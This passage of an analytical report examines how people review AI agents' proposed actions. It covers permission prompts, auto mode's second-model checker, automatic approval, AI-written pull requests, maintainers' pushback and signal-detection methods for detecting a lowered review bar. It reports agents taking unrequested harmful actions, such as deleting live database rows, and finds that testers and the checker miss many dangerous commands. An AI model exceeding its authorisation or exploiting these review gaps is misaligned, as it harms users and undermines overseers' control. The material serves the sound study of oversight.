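Plans may need changing more often than commands do. A command that runs a test is nearly always fine, but a plan involves many choices, and a user may reasonably want some of them made differently. If so, users could apply the same standard to both and still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares different approval screens and finds that plans and displays of edited code give reviewers the most information, while the usual one-line command prompts give very little. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

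Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than rejecting a command, because the person can tell the agent what to do instead before it has done any work. Rejecting a command holds up a job the person wants finished, much as people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had to do extra work when they rejected a figure. Agents also usually propose fewer plans than commands. Anthropic says that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

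The gap between 39% and 3% fits all of these explanations, but the tester study helps narrow them down. The low rejection rate cannot be due only to commands being safe, since 86% of testers approved a dangerous one. It also cannot be due only to a long run of prompts within a session, since most testers approved the dangerous command early on. Poor information is harder to rule out, because a command that is clearly dangerous to a security engineer may not look dangerous to someone glancing at a line of code. The study did not vary how much effort it took to refuse.

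None of this evidence shows that people are better judges of plans. Anthropic did not test whether users would catch a bad step planted in a plan, and users who reject 39% of plans may be rejecting many good ones while approving others that contain serious mistakes.

### Approving commands in advance

Many users have stopped deciding case by case. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

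A standing permission removes the bar for the commands it covers, because the user accepts them before seeing any evidence. It also makes the 97% figure harder to interpret. The figure omits some of the least cautious users, who have switched off prompts and no longer approve or reject anything, but it also omits routine commands that careful users have sensibly approved in advance.

The number of prompts seems to be one reason people write these rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. It explains that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Nobody counted the sessions in which automatic approval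 caused no trouble, so these figures do not show how risky it is.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that software makers should not treat a standing permission as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reached a similar conclusion. Their repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

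A more favourable explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Another Anthropic study, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong.

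Letting an agent act without approval and interrupting it when something goes wrong may be reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse. It is much less useful for a command that deletes a database in a second. An agent can also take many more actions per turn when nobody has to approve them, so experienced users may interrupt more often per turn without interrupting more often per action.

### Replacing the prompts with auto mode

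Anthropic published the tester study to justify a product change. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks commands and other risky actions, but not edits inside the project. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, people have to approve actions again.

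Auto mode stopped 89% of the planted commands that testers saw. Anthropic benefits if human reviewers look worse than auto mode. That is no reason to reject its count of 143 testers, but it makes the missing details about session length and safe commands more important.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, versus 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval because their work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode to check each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will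 contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if people review them well.

Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier article about who should switch to auto mode. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checking model missed 17%. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

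### How do AI-written pull requests fare?

Anthropic says auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. This may be because more productive developers adopt auto mode sooner, but removing a check on commands could also increase the amount of finished code for people to review.

Those reviewers turn down many more proposals than people do at permission prompts. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and closed 21.6% without merging. The share merged ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Half the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered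 most to the outcome for both.

Projects merge AI-written pull requests faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' changes may be more limited in scope, which would make them quicker to assess, so faster merging does not necessarily mean that reviewers are careless.

There is some evidence that merged AI-written pull requests need repair more often than human ones. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged AI-written pull requests had received such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI-written pull requests, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

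Reviewers would produce this result without lowering their bar if agents submitted weaker code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which 61.4% of AI-written pull requests had no record of human review, so in many cases there may have been no reviewer. Counting fixes also misses faults that nobody found and repaired within a month, so it underestimates the share of bad merges for both groups.

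### Have code reviewers become readier to approve?

The best evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers could approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of the reviewers approved a larger share in the second half, and 28% approved a smaller share.

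These reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of AI-written ones rose. The AI-written pull requests did not get smaller. The rise in their approvals followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which counts against agents simply having improved for everyone at once.

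The code may still have improved for the people who reviewed it most often. Developers who work with an agent regularly may learn to give it better instructions, and some review the results themselves. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers were approving weaker changes or receiving better ones.

They favour the explanation that reviewers approved out of habit as their workload grew. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. But reviewers usually comment less on changes they approve, so comments would also become rarer if the code got better. The evidence on workload is also weak. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, possibly because reviewers had a longer queue, but delay and approval were only slightly associated, and that could easily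 be due to chance.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviewers, complicates the idea that their effort declined. It found no steady decline in how varied, technical or constructive their comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as specific as before. Their approval rates changed before their use of technical detail did, so managers who watch the wording of reviews may get no early warning.

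*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. More than half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. Projects seem to have merged agents' work without review at first, then started reviewing it as they did everyone else's.

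Both trends may be real, since more changes could be reviewed even if individual reviewers are easier to satisfy. The studies also cover different periods. The amount of independent review is hard to establish, however. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of the AI-written changes were examined only by the developer who had instructed the agent. AI-written changes appear to get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

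Agarwal and colleagues also analysed thousands of blog posts and online discussions. Developers often said that a larger workload made them review less deeply, and one wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per work cycle is "skimming, not reading". These are opinions from people who chose to write about the subject, but they suggest that reviewers lose sensitivity at least as much as they deliberately accept weaker code.

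### Open-source projects that pushed back

Some maintainers have responded to the surge in pull requests by becoming stricter. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the backlog at Apache DataFusion, an open-source data project, grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to treat a pull request as evidence that its author cared about the project, because writing one took substantial effort. That evidence lost its value once an agent could produce a pull request from a short instruction. Achim argues that something similar has happened with polished scientific papers.

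DataFusion limited outside contributors to three open pull requests each and began closing those whose authors did not answer questions. The larger number of pull requests also led Lamb, a reviewer, to request changes far more often. One proposal shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and its effect became much easier to understand.

Other projects have restricted who may submit changes. In June 2026, GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, began letting maintainers limit open pull requests from users without write access. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the projects Flue and tldraw refuse all pull requests from outsiders, and that maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes.

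In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose studied AI-written pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality "slop". The number of these pull requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. This confirms that maintainers reject many of the weak candidates they recognise, but the study covers only flagged pull requests, so it cannot measure how many weak ones maintainers merged without recognising them.

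The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, asked people who reported security flaws to declare whether they had used AI, but most who had used it soon stopped admitting it. The maintainers also tried public shaming and banned some users, who could return under new names. LWN reports that in January 2026 they then ended their bug bounty, which had paid for reports of genuine flaws, because they were receiving too many worthless ones.

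Curl's maintainers then refused all new vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, wrote that the break went well and gave maintainers time for neglected work, although he could not yet be sure that no serious flaw had gone unreported. Refusing every report saves reviewing capacity, but unlike judging evidence more strictly, it excludes sound and unsound reports alike and so risks missing something important.

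Later in the year the maintainers raised the bar for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability. When an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once in November, they accepted five and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. By then most reports described real problems, so the maintainers could no longer save enough time by filtering out invented ones.

Maintainers have more reason to resist approving changes than someone at a permission prompt. A stranger's pull request changes nothing until a maintainer merges it, and the maintainer may have to look after the code for years, whereas a user's own work stops until they answer a permission prompt. Still, not all maintainers have become stricter. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly on a coding agent's word alone, and he now tries to recheck approved changes before they are merged.

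## How could an evaluation tell whether the bar has moved?

An evaluation has to compare how reviewers treat similar candidates when the list is short and when it is long. For each list length, it has to measure both the share of sound candidates that reviewers approve (H) and the share of unsound candidates they approve (F). Neither Anthropic's tester study nor the financial-advice experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues reported both shares.

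### Three figures that mislead

Institutions usually track simpler figures. The number of actions is the easiest to obtain, but it tends to rise with the length of the candidate list, whether or not reviewers have lowered the bar.

The approval rate depends on the mix of candidates as well as the bar. Reviewers who approve 90% of sound candidates and 10% of unsound ones will approve half of a list that is half sound. If the share of sound candidates drops to 25% and the reviewers relax until they approve 98% of sound candidates and 34% of unsound ones, they still approve half the list. A manager who watched only the approval rate would see no change, even though the share of unsound candidates that reviewers approve has more than tripled.

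Accuracy can stay the same when the bar drops, because reviewers approve more unsound candidates but reject fewer sound ones. If half the candidates on a list are sound, reviewers who approve 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are right 80% of the time, and so are reviewers who approve 90% and 30%. This is how the bar could drop in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment without a significant difference in accuracy. If a wrong action is nine times as bad as a missed one, the more lenient reviewers do 40% more harm.

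### Planting cases with known answers

To calculate H and F, evaluators need to know which candidates are sound, but for real cases they often never find out. They can instead add seeded test items, which are cases with a known right answer, to a reviewer's work without identifying them as tests.

The test items must include both sound and unsound cases. Many should be borderline, because a reviewer whose bar has slipped a little will still approve an excellent case and reject a hopeless one. The unsound cases should contain the kinds of mistake the machine really makes. A test with only invented digits, for instance, would have made the people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues look much better at checking than they were.

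The evaluation also needs right answers, which a panel of experts could decide before the study, with plenty of time and without seeing the machine's recommendation. If the panel saw the recommendation, it might lower the experts' bar too, and the test would then count lenient reviewers as correct.

A planted candidate must not lead to a real action, so an army or a police force would have to plant candidates in exercises or closed files.

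### Airport screening as a precedent

Many airports already test their screeners this way. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. The candidate action here is searching the bag, which is sound when the bag appears to contain a bomb.

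In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find out how many a screener must see before their score reflects skill more than luck. With about 100, roughly 70% of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences between them. For scores that have consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 planted threats on average. Screeners saw about 345 in six months.

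The scores also predicted performance on real objects. Auditors regularly tried to carry weapons and other prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners with better scores caught more of these items. The odds of catching one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the score.

However, the airport's system logged only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, not individual false alarms, and many of those bags had liquids or electronics packed wrongly. The airport therefore knew H but not F, and it could not calculate d' or c. A screener who had merely become more willing to call for a search would have looked more skilled. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting complete pictures of bags, both with and without threats.

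Planted items also become less useful over time. Screeners' average hit rate rose over the four years, and the number of planted threats needed to meet the 70% standard rose from 93 to 189, because scores near the maximum hardly differ. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the pictures. They advise airports to replace the easy pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

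Reviewers may recognise a test item because it looks unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. An office could reduce this risk by having the machine that writes the real proposals also write the planted ones, in the same format.

Even a realistic test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added displays that contained a T, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped only with targets resembling the planted ones. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger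 (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that changing the share of bags with threats shifted screeners' criterion. Evaluators should therefore choose test items that leave the overall share of sound candidates unchanged, and keep that share equal in the groups they compare.

### Telling a lower bar from lost skill

Anthropic's testers could have approved more dangerous commands over time because they lowered their bar or because they became worse at telling dangerous commands from sound ones. The table gives d' and c for each possibility, assuming that testers approved 97% of sound commands early in the session.

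| Point in the session | Unsound approved (F) | Sound approved (H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 83% | 97% | 0.93 | −1.42 |
| Late, if approval of sound commands stays level | 95% | 97% | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| Late, if approval of sound commands rises | 95% | 99.5% | 0.93 | −2.11 |

If the approval rate for sound commands stays the same, d' falls by about three-quarters. If that rate rises to 99.5%, d' does not change and only the bar has moved.

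The criterion c falls when reviewers knowingly accept weaker candidates, but it also falls when unsound commands start to look better to them, perhaps because they no longer read the commands closely. The second change lowers c by moving the midpoint from which evaluators measure it. Evaluators therefore have to check that d' has held steady before they attribute a drop in c to a lower bar.

The approval rates for sound commands under the two possibilities differ by only 2.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, evaluators would need about 430 sound commands from each part of the session, and more if each tester supplied several. Anthropic had 1,053 testers, so it probably recorded far more than that, but someone would have to confirm that the commands were sound.

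### When a fall in d' is a false sign

Even with both rates, evaluators can mistake a lower bar for lost skill. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 professional screeners to judge some bags as they would at work. They told the screeners to call each of the other bags harmless only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The analysis covered the 21 screeners who became more willing to call for a search under this instruction.

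For weapons that the screeners knew from training, the hit rate H rose from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate F from 9% to 25%. Their average d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01 because its formula assumes that impressions of bags with and without threats vary equally. Impressions of bags with threats seem to vary more, since some weapons are obvious and others are nearly invisible. A lower d' normally suggests worse performance, but the screeners took longer over each bag, and eye tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the weapon.

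Another measure, d_a, allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for unsound candidates divided by the spread for sound ones. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. With s at 0.6, a value from earlier baggage studies, the screeners' d_a barely changed, from 2.03 to 2.08.

The same problem could affect the coding example. If s were 0.6 for commands, a lower bar that raised F from 83% to 95% would raise H from 97% to about 98.9%, rather than 99.5%. The evaluators would see d' fall from 0.93 to 0.65 and might wrongly conclude that testers had lost skill.

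To estimate s for their own task, evaluators can ask reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision. Counting only the confident approvals gives the H and F of a strict reviewer, and adding the hesitant ones gives those of a more lenient reviewer. Several such pairs show how H and F change together as the bar moves. Sterchi and colleagues did this with 124 screeners and found an average s of about 0.54, but they warn against assuming the same value for every task. Asking for ratings also takes time and may make reviewers think harder than they normally would.

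### Varying the number of candidates

A before-and-after comparison rarely isolates the effect of a longer list, because the institution often gets a new machine, new orders or new staff around the same time. In a randomised study, researchers would give some reviewers short lists and others long ones, drawn from the same pool so that quality is the same. They would then keep the number of candidates fixed and vary their quality.

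Researchers have to assign the volume of candidate actions by reviewer rather than by case, because volume is the number of candidates on a reviewer's list and a single case has none. In the models by Raji and Liu, a judge's response to one recommendation also depends on what the judge saw in earlier cases. A reviewer who got long lists on some days and short ones on others could carry habits between them.

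An evaluation also has to separate the effect of the number of candidates from that of the pace of work. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which airport screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell as the session went on, but only when they had to judge many images per minute. Buser attributes the effect of time on task to a shift in response tendency rather than a loss of sensitivity. Given the lower hit rate, the screeners had presumably become less ready to call for a search, which means their bar for action had gone up. If a study gave one group both more images and less time for each, researchers could not tell which change had caused such a shift.

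### Effects that build up over time

Reviewers may react to a long list on the first day, or they may change gradually over months. Most trials of machine advice cannot distinguish between the two. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to the machine. The median trial had 89 participants, who each made 28 decisions, which is less than an hour's work for some reviewers.

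Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given point in time, such as a reviewer's 200th case. The accuracy figures in this example are invented:

| Reviewers' experience of the machine | Correct on the 200th case |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Get it for the first time on this case | 88% |
| Have had it on every case, including this one | 83% |
| Had it on every earlier case, but not on this one | 76% |

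The immediate effect is the gain from getting the machine for the first time, here 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from having had it all along, here a loss of 5 points. They add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points over never having the machine. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the machine with people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which suggests that the first group's own judgment has gotten worse.

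A trial that reported only the 3-point gain would miss the decline. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a gain that shrinks with use can mean that people have begun either to follow the machine too readily or to ignore it, and they suggest interviews to find out which. Test items would also help, because if the machine only proposes actions, reviewers who follow it more will approve more candidates, both sound and unsound, while reviewers who ignore it will approve fewer of both.

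Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. Some reviewers always have the machine, some never have it, some start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. At each point, researchers can compare reviewers who have just gained or lost the machine with reviewers whose access has not changed.

The more common practice of randomly switching the machine on and off from case to case gives a biased answer when people adapt. Reviewers who see the machine on half of their cases develop only part of the habit they would develop if they used it every day. Wang and Baiocchi model a growing tendency to follow the machine, and in a long trial the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

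−(1 − p)(2a − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with the machine, a is the machine's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the chance that people agree with it. If p is 50%, a is 90% and β is 20 percentage points, the trial will underestimate the machine's effect on accuracy by 8 points.

The double wedge removes this bias but needs many reviewers, because each comparison uses only some of them. In the simulations of this tendency, it needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more precisely than case-by-case switching when β was 20 points, and nearly 3,700 when β was 5 points. The design also assumes that the machine stays the same throughout and that reviewers do not influence each other. Reviewers in a busy office probably do, so researchers may have to assign whole offices instead of individuals, which requires an even larger study.

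Wang and Baiocchi designed their trial to test whether having a machine helps. To study volume, researchers could use the same schedule but switch reviewers between short and long lists, and measure H and F instead of accuracy alone.

### One complete study

A tax authority could run such a study with returns that auditors have already examined in full, so that the right answers are known and no taxpayer is at risk. Researchers would randomly assign auditors to four groups, and for four weeks the auditors would decide whether each return deserved an audit.

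| Group | Returns per day | Time for each | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 20 | 5 minutes | 40% |
| Long list, same pace | 80 | 5 minutes | 40% |
| Long list, faster pace | 80 | 75 seconds | 40% |
| Short list, weaker mix | 20 | 5 minutes | 20% |

Every return would arrive with a machine's proposal to audit it. Auditors who finished early would do unrelated casework, so that everyone worked the same hours. In the last two weeks, every auditor would judge the same 40 test returns, scattered among the rest. Half would be sound and half unsound, and many would be borderline. The researchers would choose the other returns so that the overall mix matched the table. Nobody would get feedback until the end.

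The main outcome would be the difference in c between the two groups that spent five minutes on each return and had the same mix. The researchers would also compare d' and d_a to check whether auditors had lost skill. With 60 auditors in each group, or 240 in all, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in c of 0.2, roughly the smallest shift that Benk and Miller found. This assumes that auditors typically approve 85% of sound test returns and 15% of unsound ones, and that their personal bars vary with a standard deviation of 0.3.

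A 95% confidence interval that ruled out a drop in c of 0.2 or more would count against the hypothesis that volume alone lowers the bar. If c dropped only in the group with the faster pace, the likely cause would be lack of time, and shortening the list without giving auditors longer for each return would probably fail. If c dropped only in the group with the weaker mix, the machine's operators could protect the bar by holding back poor proposals, however long the list was. If auditors with the long list approved more unsound returns but fewer sound ones, they would have lost skill.

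The researchers could then continue for another month, switching some auditors from short lists to long ones and others from long lists back to short ones, in different weeks. If auditors approved weaker returns as soon as they got a long list, they would be reacting to its length. If only those who had worked through long lists for weeks did so, habit would be the better explanation. The auditors who went back to short lists would show whether the bar returns to its old level by itself.

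A null result would still leave some doubt. Auditors who know that the files are closed may be more relaxed than usual, or more careful because researchers are watching. Four weeks may be too short for some habits to form, and a fourfold increase is small compared with what some institutions have seen. The result might not apply to a job like approving strikes, where deadlines are much tighter and the fear of missing a threat is much stronger.

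### What ordinary records can show

Most institutions will not let researchers randomise their workload, so evaluators often have to rely on records. The obvious figure to check is the yield, which should fall if reviewers have started to accept weaker candidates.

But the average yield can change without any change in the bar. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives an example in which police officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. If each white person has either a 5% or a 75% chance, and each black person either a 5% or a 50% chance, officers find a weapon in 75% of their searches of white people but only 50% of their searches of black people. The lower yield looks like evidence that officers search black people on weaker grounds, although the bar is 10% for everyone.

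Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average includes all the cases far above the bar, but only the marginal cases show where the bar is, so the average can hide a drop in the bar. An office that acts on 100 cases, each with an 80% chance of being sound, has a yield of 80%. If a better machine finds 200 cases with a 95% chance instead, and the office also starts to accept 50 cases with a 30% chance, its yield rises to 82% even though it now accepts cases it would once have refused.

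Sometimes the average yield does reveal the bar. Knowles and colleagues argued that the two are identical once drivers and police have adjusted to each other, according to Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Tax cheats might adjust if they learned whom the office audits, but a command that deletes a database does not adjust.

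Evaluators can check marginal cases directly if they have a score for the strength of the evidence. They can take the weakest tenth of approved actions in each period and compare how many proved justified. In the office with the 82% yield, the weakest tenth would have a yield of 30%, compared with 80% before. The comparison fails if the score leaves out something reviewers know. For example, an auditor may approve an audit of a low-scoring return because of a credible tip-off, and the score would make a strong case look marginal.

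Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test does not need such a score. It uses a simplified model in which an officer estimates each person's chance of carrying contraband and searches everyone above a threshold. Researchers then infer the threshold, and the spread of chances among the people stopped, that best explain both how often officers search and how often they find something. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) explains that the test can detect when officers search one group on less evidence, even if searches of each group find contraband equally often. That analysis compared racial groups, but evaluators could compare the months before and after a list grew.

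If the share of searches that found something fell from 40% to 30% while officers searched the same share of the people they stopped, those people might have been less likely to carry anything. If the share searched also doubled, a lower threshold would be more plausible. Either conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how the chance of carrying something varies from person to person. A new machine may change both who is under review and what officers know about them, and if the model does not allow for this, better information can look like a different bar. The test also needs the result of every search, so it works poorly for strikes whose victims nobody identifies.

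Evaluators can also compare cases just above and just below a score cut-off. If a machine recommends action at a score of 70 or more, cases that score 69 and 71 should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. If officials act on 30% of the cases just below the cut-off and 50% of those just above it, the recommendation probably caused most of the jump. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky used a similar boundary between moderate and high risk. To study volume, evaluators could check whether the jump is larger in months when the list is longer. When managers lower the cut-off, say from 70 to 60, the change adds the cases that score from 60 to 69, and the yield from those cases shows whether acting on them was worthwhile.

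This method is unreliable if staff can move scores across the cut-off, or if another rule takes effect at the same score. It cannot work where nobody reviews the cases below the cut-off. Its results apply only to cases near the cut-off. A larger jump may mean that officials check less, rather than that they knowingly accept weaker evidence.

All these methods leave the rejected candidates unchecked. A tax office can fix this by auditing a small random sample of the returns its staff turned down. Combined with the results of its ordinary audits, this sample would let the office estimate H and F for real cases. An army has no equivalent, so it would depend more on exercises with planted cases.

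### What to log

The records that would help researchers judge military targeting, such as rejected proposals, evidence, scores, decisions, review times and the rules in force, would be just as useful in other fields. To run the checks described here, an agency or developer should also record:

- candidates that a standing permission approved without review;
- the machine's version and any recommendation, exactly as it appeared on the reviewer's screen;
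- the length of the queue and how many candidates the reviewer had already judged that day;
- the reviewer's confidence in at least a sample of decisions;
- which candidates were test items and their right answers, in a file that reviewers cannot open;
- what later came to light about each action and about a random sample of the rejected candidates;
- the date of every change to output targets or to the work involved in saying no.

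## What keeps the bar where it was set?

Telling reviewers to hold their standard may not help much, since neither warnings nor payment for consistency stopped the drift in the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues. Other safeguards change the work itself, but most of them take time, and reviewers with a long list already have too little of it.

### Asking for written reasons

In *Think Before You Accept*, 129 students on a data science course at an American university each wrote a short research proposal. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal. Four were sound and four had a planted flaw, such as an invented theory with fake references or an irrelevant source of data. About half the students, chosen at random, accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

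| Measure | Click only | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted (H) | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted (F) | 65% | 41% |
| d' | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| c | −0.63 | −0.43 |

The difference for sound suggestions was not statistically significant. Judging by d' and c, calculated from the group averages, writing reasons seems to have mainly made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and raised their bar only a little. Written reasons may therefore help most where reviewers have stopped looking closely. The experiment did not test people who knew a case was weak and approved it anyway.

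Students had to give a reason for either accepting or rejecting a suggestion, so neither choice was easier, unlike in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. An office that asks for reasons should ask for them on approvals as well as rejections.

Asking for reasons slows review considerably. Among students who did not accept everything, the typical student spent about 37 seconds on each suggestion when asked for reasons and 15 when not. At those speeds, 1,000 candidates would take about 10 hours instead of 4. The extra time may be what helped, rather than the writing, since the experiment cannot separate the two. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Extra clicks alone seem to do little, because 31% of the students who had to click on each suggestion accepted all eight, compared with 32% of another group that could accept everything at once.

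Many of the reasons were shallow. About 16% of students who had to write reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, and some students pasted in the same phrase repeatedly. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory said anything was factually wrong with it. More said it did not suit their argument, so they might have accepted an invented theory that did.

The exercise was ungraded and came from a single course, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. The 41% is therefore not an estimate of how often people accept bad advice in ordinary use. Each student made only eight decisions, so the experiment also cannot show whether students would still write careful reasons by the 200th candidate.

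Reviewers who are asked for reasons may have a chatbot write them. An office could forbid this, but reviewers may ignore the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that at ICML, a large machine learning conference, 22.5% of the reviewers barred from using language models said in an anonymous survey that they had used one anyway. ICML's ban made almost no difference to which papers were accepted, but a chatbot's reasons would defeat the purpose of asking for them, as they did when ChatGPT wrote DOGE's reasons for cancelling grants.

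### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can also decide on a case before seeing the machine's recommendation. In several datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Those who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right.

Berger and colleagues therefore propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers tested this by combining judgments people had already made without AI, rather than in a workplace. In every dataset, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

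But it was not stricter. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, while people who got AI advice gave in to it only 20% of the time. Cases that fool a machine may often be hard for people too. An office that mainly wants to avoid wrong actions might do better with another rule.

If a machine proposed 1,000 actions and reviewers disagreed with it as often as people did in these datasets, they would object to about 210 sound proposals and 130 unsound ones. The table compares three rules for settling those disagreements. It leaves out proposals that reviewers accept, because those end the same way under each rule.

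| Who settles the disagreement | Unsound actions taken | Sound actions missed | Total mistakes | Cost if a wrong action is nine times as bad as a missed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person, without seeing the machine's answer | 69 | 61 | 130 | 682 |
| The first person, after seeing the machine's answer | 26 | 139 | 165 | 373 |
| Nobody, so the action does not go ahead | 0 | 210 | 210 | 210 |

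The second person gives the fewest mistakes, but if mistakes are weighted as in the earlier strike example, requiring agreement does the least harm by a wide margin. This is an extrapolation, since the AI systems in the datasets gave answers of both kinds rather than only proposing actions.

Separate judgments also take more work, because someone has to assess every case without help, and in these datasets 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for the disputed cases.

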